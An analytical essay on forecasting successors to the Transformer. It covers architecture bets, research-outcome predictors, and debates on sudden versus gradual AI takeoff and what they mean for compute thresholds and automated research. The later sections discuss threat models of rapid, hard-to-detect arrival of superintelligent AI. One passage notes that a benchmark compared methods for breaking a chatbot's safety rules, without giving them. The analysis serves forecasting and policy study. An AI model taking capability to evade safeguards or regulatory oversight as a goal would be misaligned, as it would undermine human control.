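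Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, thinks good architectures take about a generation to find, according to an automated podcast summary by TubeGraph. The LSTM dates from 1997 and the Transformer from 2017. If a new architecture appears every 20 years on average, the chance of another within three years is 14%.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Language modelling research has far more people and computers now than in 2013, which could raise the rate, but the easiest ideas may already have been found, which could lower it. If the rate of 0.2 doubled, the chance of a breakthrough within three years would rise from 45% to 70%. The events are not independent either, since GPT and BERT appeared a year after the Transformer and used it. The last few years may also contain a breakthrough that nobody has recognised yet. Frankle thinks people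 often recognise breakthroughs only in hindsight.

A forecaster can also predict the effect of new methods without naming them, for example by extending Ho and colleagues' trend in the compute needed to reach a given perplexity. This partly answers Popper, because it predicts how much new knowledge will achieve, not what that knowledge will be. The answer is only partial because estimates of the trend's yearly rate differ widely and some of the past trend may have come from larger budgets.

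### The Rush–Frankle wager

Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, another machine-learning researcher, that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing. *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, reproduces the terms.

The wording doesn't specify how much a network can change and still be "Transformer-like". One trader asked about mixtures of experts and reported Rush's answer that they qualify as long as the experts are Transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention layers with a type of recurrent layer, but neither Rush nor Frankle ruled on them in the discussion.

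In April 2026 the Manifold market gave Frankle's side a 64% chance. Almost the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) by will_aldred and elifland, stood at 72% with 13 forecasters in October 2024 and at 98% with 19 in November 2025. Such a large gap between the two sites probably reflects thin trading or doubts about how the judges will apply the rules, and it is poor evidence that anyone knows of a successor.

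Leo Gao's Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, set a clearer standard. A successor has to differ from the Transformer at least as much as the Transformer differs from recurrent networks, and if the result is too close to call, the market resolves in the Transformer's favour. In December 2025 traders gave the Transformer a 97% chance of still being state of the art. One trader said they would be surprised if the big companies paid for a large training run on a new architecture. If that is right, these bets partly measure what companies are willing to try, and a better design could exist without becoming state of the art.

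Neither bet covers changes in training. Reasoning training greatly improved language models in 2024 and 2025 but did not help Rush. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the Transformer because they expected researchers to work mostly on training methods such as GRPO rather than new architectures. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted that the Transformer would survive and still have missed one of the most important new methods of the period.

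### The Transformer's rivals in late 2026

In June 2026, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* still called the Transformer the reference architecture for serious AI. It attributed this to the Transformer's record of improving smoothly with more data, parameters and compute, not to any special elegance or efficiency.

Rival designs have made the most progress when combined with the Transformer. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are the hybrids among the leading open-weight models of September 2026. They would probably count as modified Transformers under Gao's test, because they keep attention, residual connections and feed-forward networks. A stricter judge could object that most of their layers are recurrent.

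State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are even harder to classify. In one common form, a layer stores a table *M* and updates it for each token:

$$M_t=a_tM_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{T},\qquad y_t=M_tq_t$$

Here *k*, *v* and *q* are a key, a value and a query, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old table survives. Written this way, the layer is a recurrent network. But substituting each step into the next gives

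$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}(a_{s+1}\cdots a_t)\,(k_s\cdot q_t)\,v_s$$

Like Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks, this is attention without the softmax, but the weights shrink with distance. If *a* is always 0.9, a token ten steps back counts about 35% as much as it otherwise would. A state-space model is therefore both a recurrent network and a relative of the Transformer, so it's unclear whether it would count as "Transformer-like" in a bet.

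Diffusion language models start with a text of masked or random tokens and revise many positions at once, over several rounds, instead of adding one token at a time. The network that makes the revisions can be a Transformer, so diffusion could replace left-to-right generation without Frankle losing the bet.

The essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* predicts that the Transformer will have a successor because some of its computing requirements are unavoidable. It cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation for attention must grow as the square of the text's length, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. It also estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 320 gigabytes of memory to store the keys and values for a million tokens.

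These are good reasons to look for a replacement, but we can't tell from them what it will be. Recurrent networks had an equally well-known weakness in 2016, and at least three teams responded by using convolution. Efforts to reduce the computing resources that attention uses have also produced compromises, such as hybrids and layers that attend only to nearby tokens, which may remove much of the need for a completely new design.

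With three months left, Frankle looks likely to win. Rush's best chance is probably that hybrids take the lead and the judges decide they are not Transformer-like. Companies publish little about the design of their strongest closed models, so outsiders may struggle to check who has won.

### What researchers believed in 2022

Few researchers make bets with a date and a stated condition, so most evidence of what they expect is less precise. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed people who work on language processing. Respondents split almost evenly on whether solving the field's problems requires linguistic structure, such as grammar, and inductive bias, the assumptions that designers build into a network. By then the Transformer, which assumes less about word order than an LSTM does, had led the field for about five years.

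Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many believed in linguistic structure and inductive bias. An outsider who asked researchers what the field thought would therefore have overestimated its faith in scale.

These answers are opinions about what matters, not forecasts, so one can't score them as predictions. They do show that researchers had no consensus for a forecaster to adopt. Even a consensus might not have helped much, because a survey counts all researchers equally, while a new method needs only one team that believes in it.

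### Predicting which topics people will combine

Programs can predict some aspects of research very well. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Mario Krenn and colleagues, 2022; revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) treats AI research as a network of concepts, in which two concepts are linked if papers discuss them together. A program takes the network as it was in a given year and ranks the unlinked pairs by how likely they are to be linked later.

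The usual score for such a ranking is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For pairs that became linked three or more times, the best methods scored above 0.99. This surprised Krenn and colleagues, who called the pattern almost deterministic.

A high AUC can still leave a long list of false alarms, because most pairs never become linked. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million unlinked pairs will become linked, and that a program flags 95% of those and only 2% of the rest. It finds 950 real links, but it also flags about 200,000 pairs that stay unlinked, so fewer than 1 in 200 of its suggestions are correct. (These numbers are invented.)

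*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) focused on topics that become influential. A neural network trained on 141 features of the 2016 dataset scored an AUC of 0.948 on the 2019 dataset. This is closer to predicting importance, but the network still ranks combinations of concepts that already have names.

Such a program would have been of little help in predicting the Transformer. Bahdanau and colleagues had linked attention to machine translation in 2014, so that link was no longer new by 2017. The Transformer was new in how it combined its parts, and in particular in working without recurrence. Even a correct prediction that researchers will combine two topics doesn't explain how to combine them.

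### Choosing between two described ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a program a goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked which method would do better. A pair might contain two ways of breaking a chatbot's safety rules. The right answer was the method that won on most of the benchmarks in the original paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a search tool that summarised relevant papers published before June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after that date.

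Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried the same task with a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters. They collected 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards and kept 869 of them for testing. The main results of the two projects were:

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wen: 1,585 published pairs | 77.0% | About 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning |
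| Wen: 45 language-processing pairs | 64.4% | 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts |
| Wen: 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 50% for a coin toss |
| Mule: 869 leaderboard pairs | 77.1% | 61.1% for GPT-5 |

Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but this is misleading because of their scoring rule. They showed the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%. A model that scores 52% under this rule may have some ability, partly hidden by its sensitivity to the order of the ideas. Mule and colleagues report that their model scored 30% before fine-tuning in one place and 20% in another. Both figures are below 50%, which suggests that their test also counted inconsistent answers as errors.

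The experts' result is a better guide to how hard the task is. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The experts apparently had little shared insight into these questions. A majority vote of the five got 22 of the 45 pairs right. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

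The program got 29 of the 45 right. With so few pairs, its lead of seven could be partly luck. Wen and colleagues also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores, and these experts together got 27 right. That comparison favors the experts, because someone choosing an expert beforehand wouldn't know who was going to do best.

The unpublished ideas are the most realistic test, because their results could not have been in the training data. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and Wen and colleagues paired each one with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve. The program got 21 of the 33 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

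A program might also do well on published papers by learning that authors usually report success for the newest or most complicated method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not depend much on whether the newer idea had won, and that attaching the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not lead the program to choose them. They then used a language model to suggest further shortcuts and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it did not. The program therefore seems to have used some superficial clues, but they can't explain most of its success.

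The models were less accurate when trained to give reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, its accuracy was 48%, against 77% when they trained it only on outcomes. Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, but their reasoning model scored 71.4%, about six points below the one that chose without giving reasons. A research manager can use these models to rank ideas, but would learn less from them about why an idea should work.

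Mule and colleagues' main test is also easier than a real forecast in two ways. They put ideas from the same years in the training and test sets, so the model did not have to predict later research from earlier research. They also left out pairs with very similar scores, although important methods can start with a small lead or none. (They report that the ability carried over to a separate set of newer pairs from outside language processing.)

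Neither project shows that a model could have picked out the Transformer in 2017. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the Transformer, because a current model's training text describes its success. Even that model would have learned from results at the sizes researchers could train at the time, and at those sizes a well-tuned LSTM could match the Transformer on translation.

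### Ideas that nobody has stated

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains models to write research proposals that match the direction of later work. This task is closer to naming the next method than choosing between two methods is, because that choice is possible only after someone has described both.

Any score of that kind has a drawback for finding breakthroughs, because most later papers make small changes to known methods and a model can do well by proposing such changes. A proposal for a network without recurrence would have matched very little of the research published in 2016. Even in 2017, it would have matched ConvS2S better if it had recommended convolution.

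Another approach is to generate many ideas and use a predictor to discard most of them. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough, and that the predictor keeps 77% of good ideas and rejects 77% of bad ones. About 230 ideas remain, with a 77% chance that the breakthrough is among them. At 103 hours per idea, testing those takes about 24,000 hours, compared with 103,000 for all 1,000.

This calculation is optimistic because the 77% accuracy is for ordinary pairs of ideas, and a breakthrough may be unusual in ways that mislead a predictor trained on ordinary research. It also assumes that the breakthrough is among the original 1,000. If it is, and the experiments confirm it, MacIntyre's argument implies that the system will have invented the method rather than predicted it.

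## What do these precedents imply for AI forecasts and policy?

People use the history of language models to support opposite forecasts. Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to arrive suddenly and to need very little computation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects any very powerful AI to have weaker forerunners that already matter a great deal. Their disagreement affects policy, because a rule aimed at a few companies with enormous data centres works only if the danger comes from those companies.

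### The case for a sudden breakthrough

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that someone will eventually discover. Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The genome that specifies the brain is small, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

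Such an algorithm could still arrive gradually, so Byrnes needs further premises. He guesses that training a system with human-level ability from scratch would take something like one gaming graphics card and 1,000 times less compute than developers used for language models in 2022. With Chinchilla as the 2022 model, his guess comes to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 26 times the compute used to train the big Transformer in 2017. A card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the training in about 70 days.

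He also thinks that once the new algorithm does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research would turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at almost everything. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

To support his claim that a new algorithm would need little compute, Byrnes cites Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs and Transformers have different scaling curves. He concludes that today's curves are irrelevant to such an algorithm. The finding shows that a new method can change the curve, but the Transformer made large budgets more valuable, and its advantage was smallest in small training runs. Byrnes's algorithm, by contrast, would have to reach very high ability in a run that a hobbyist could afford. Word2vec is a closer precedent because it cut computation and ran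 on ordinary processors, but it produced only word vectors.

Byrnes bases his case for a short research period on his own accounting of progress since 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contrasts two views of machine learning. In the first, researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. In the second, thousands of person-years of small improvements remain, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks language models support the first view, because he finds less than a tenfold gain in learning algorithms beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla. If a new kind of AI followed the same pattern, little work would remain after its discovery.

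He does not consider this strong evidence, and he says that other fields, such as image recognition, might look different. His total also leaves out better training text, longer inputs, human feedback and reasoning training. These took years to develop and should be counted when estimating how long it takes to get from a promising prototype to a powerful system. He expects the new algorithm not to depend on training data, which would remove some of that work, but the history of language models can't support that expectation.

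### The case for weaker forerunners

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how suddenly AI would become powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects an abrupt change. Christiano expects a more gradual one, in which AI doubles the world's economic output over a four-year period before it doubles output in a single year.

Christiano's argument depends on competition. When many companies spend heavily on the same technology, they have already made the easy improvements, so each new system is only somewhat better than the last. He expects large jumps where few people have invested, and attributes the jump made by the Go program AlphaGo partly to a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, he argues, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and would have done so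 years before.

Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. For example, a nuclear pile just below the critical point behaves very differently from one just above it, and chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but cannot build spaceships. He also thinks that important inventions often come from areas with too little investment for several groups to be trying the same thing.

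Yudkowsky then asked whether adding Transformers to graphs of loss against model size would make the curves jump in an interesting way. Christiano said "not really", though he had only one such graph in mind. He added that when Transformers appeared, people were not yet evaluating models on the tasks where Transformers help a lot. Yudkowsky answered that a world-ending technology might begin the same way, with no big jump on existing tasks, and then scale much faster on tasks that few people yet cared about.

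Later findings fit both descriptions. The Transformer's first scores were close to the earlier trend, and ConvS2S, released five weeks before it, was the kind of forerunner Christiano expects. But those scores didn't show how well the Transformer would do with far more compute, so someone watching benchmarks in 2017 would have had no warning. The warning came later, from OpenAI's release of GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 over about two years.

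That gradual sequence may not repeat, because companies were still building up their computing power at the time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, a rate at which a millionfold increase takes almost ten years. A new method could now use data centres that already exist. If its advantage over the Transformer grew with scale as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does in their curves, its compute-equivalent gain would grow about 200-fold between a small test and a run a million times larger. A company that trusted the test could start the large run within months.

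A careful company would probably try intermediate sizes first, since methods that work in small models can fail in larger ones, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion parameters. Those intermediate models would be forerunners in Christiano's sense, but they might exist for only a few weeks inside one company, leaving nobody else time to prepare.

### Are current methods enough?

A sudden successor to today's language models matters less if these models can reach human-level ability without one. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, suggested in November 2025 that something new was necessary. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and expected another age of research from 2026.

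The Decoder (2025) reports that he wants models to learn more efficiently, as people do, and has ideas about how to achieve this but does not feel free to discuss them. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. His division into periods is also too neat, because research into methods continued during his age of scaling. Chinchilla, human feedback and reasoning training all date from that period.

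Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in June 2026, when he told a conference that getting past the limits of current systems would require new paradigms and that building better language models was "kind of a slow way", as reported in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in the physical world and choose actions by their predicted results. He thinks predicting the physical world needs a different method because data from cameras and robots is messier and harder to predict than language.

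LeCun accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code and will be useful in many areas. But he said in an interview quoted by The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion based on this view, and Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, so neither man is a neutral judge. The companies that sell language models have a financial interest in the opposite view.

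The best argument for continuing to extrapolate from scaling holds even if language models aren't enough. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that when an old method stopped turning compute into results efficiently, new methods let scaling continue. He expects companies to scale language models for as long as that works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying alternatives researchers have already proposed, then carry on from the same point.

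The change from LSTMs to Transformers only partly fits this pattern. LSTMs were still setting records in early 2017, and researchers switched because the Transformer was faster and scored better. This suggests that a successor could arrive before language models hit a limit, if it did well enough in early tests to persuade someone to pay for larger ones.

Alexander also estimates how long a successor might take, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If a situation has lasted *t* years, the rule gives this chance that it will last another *s* years:

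$$P=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the chance of another three years without an equally important method is 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that one appears is 25%. The previous section's estimate of 26%, based on one new architecture in ten years, is hardly independent support, because both figures depend on the date of the Transformer. Even if an equally important method appears, it might not supply what LeCun or Sutskever thinks is missing.

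Scaling laws can't settle the dispute either. They predicted the loss of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to within 2%, but a model's loss can fall as predicted while the model still needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. A better test would be whether models with more compute need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task.

### When a new method weakens a compute threshold

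The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reducing any serious risks it finds. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it measures ability only indirectly, and a better method can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

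Suppose that a certain level of ability takes exactly 10²⁵ FLOP today. The table shows how much compute would produce the same ability three years later, at rates of progress that researchers have estimated for the past:

| Assumed progress in methods | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| Halving every six years (Whitfill's full correction) | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30% a year (Byrnes, learning algorithms only) | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
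| Halving every 8.4 months (Ho and colleagues) | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Tenfold a year (Ho's guess, including later training) | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |

These estimates measure different things, but a regulator who wanted a threshold to keep covering models of a fixed level of ability would have to choose between them. The threshold would hardly need to change at the slowest estimated rate, but it would have to fall 1,000-fold at the fastest.

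A change of architecture could weaken a threshold more abruptly. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a Transformer trained with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP has the same loss as an LSTM trained with 10²⁵. If a regulator had set the threshold with LSTMs in mind, a developer using a Transformer could have reached that loss with less than a two-thousandth of the compute. (This extrapolates the LSTM curve very far, so the ratio is only a rough illustration.)

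Changes in training can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 20% for reasoning training, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. By Ho and Berg's central estimate, the model could match one pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some tests. Part of that gain would come from generating longer reasoning when people use the model, and that computation doesn't count as training.

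The threshold can still identify the largest training runs. That may be enough if the main danger comes from the most capable models at any given time, since the companies that build them also have the most compute. It works less well if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because smaller developers will later reach that level with less compute. The Act partly addresses this by allowing the European Commission to designate models below the threshold, and to change the threshold itself in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

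If Byrnes's forecast is right, no threshold of this kind would work. His figure of roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP is about 17,000 times below the EU's threshold. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew how, so knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly. Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the people trying to replace those models, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

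Governments have more to do if change is gradual, as Christiano expects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the slower the change one expects, the more one should work on the ability to steer governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance. If a single group might suddenly have the only powerful system, that group's actions matter more than any law that takes years to pass.

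### Would limits on compute also slow new methods?

If most gains in efficiency depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, then compute limits caused by energy shortages, a lack of chips or regulation would reduce the benefit developers get from new methods as well as restrict the size of models. Those methods would also be harder to find, because some may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments.

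They estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. A developer limited to small runs would therefore have gained much less from the same published papers.

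Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute researchers had needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or if nobody could use more than eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

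Both results can be right. Barnett estimated how many methods researchers could have developed under a compute cap, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much methods help at different scales. For example, the Transformer's inventors trained its base model in 12 hours on eight GPUs, well within Barnett's limits, but nobody could have used the architecture to build GPT-3 under such a cap. Chinchilla's training run used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have been impossible under either of Barnett's caps, and the mistake it exposed did little harm in small models anyway.

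Strict caps would therefore probably reduce the benefit of new methods more than their number. Lifting a cap later would also be risky, because researchers could keep finding methods with steeper scaling curves while the cap was in place, and developers could then apply several of them to large runs at once. Barnett found that among innovations that took substantial compute, the amount required doubled every year, so a fixed cap would prevent a growing share of such work.

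### New methods from automated research

All these forecasts could change if AI systems begin to find new methods themselves. Christiano expected this to happen gradually, with AI first doubling the speed of research, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Alexander thinks such systems would bring the next major method sooner than Lindy's law suggests. Byrnes expects language models to help find the next kind of AI, but only as useful tools, much as programming libraries already do.

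The companies' own figures show rapid change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

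An independent test produced a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two projects are too few to measure a success rate, and the main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. Still, the test examined the judgement needed for a new method, which a count of completed work can miss.

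The share of research work that AI does is also a poor guide to the rate of discovery. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. The gain would be smaller if researchers spent much of their time waiting for training runs to finish.

The Transformer showed its promise without a large training run. The base model took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the compute for one run at the EU's threshold is enough for 3 million such experiments. Automated researchers might be able to design and examine that many, which people could never do. They would then have to decide which of the small improvements to test at a larger scale, and random variation alone would make thousands of useless changes look promising.
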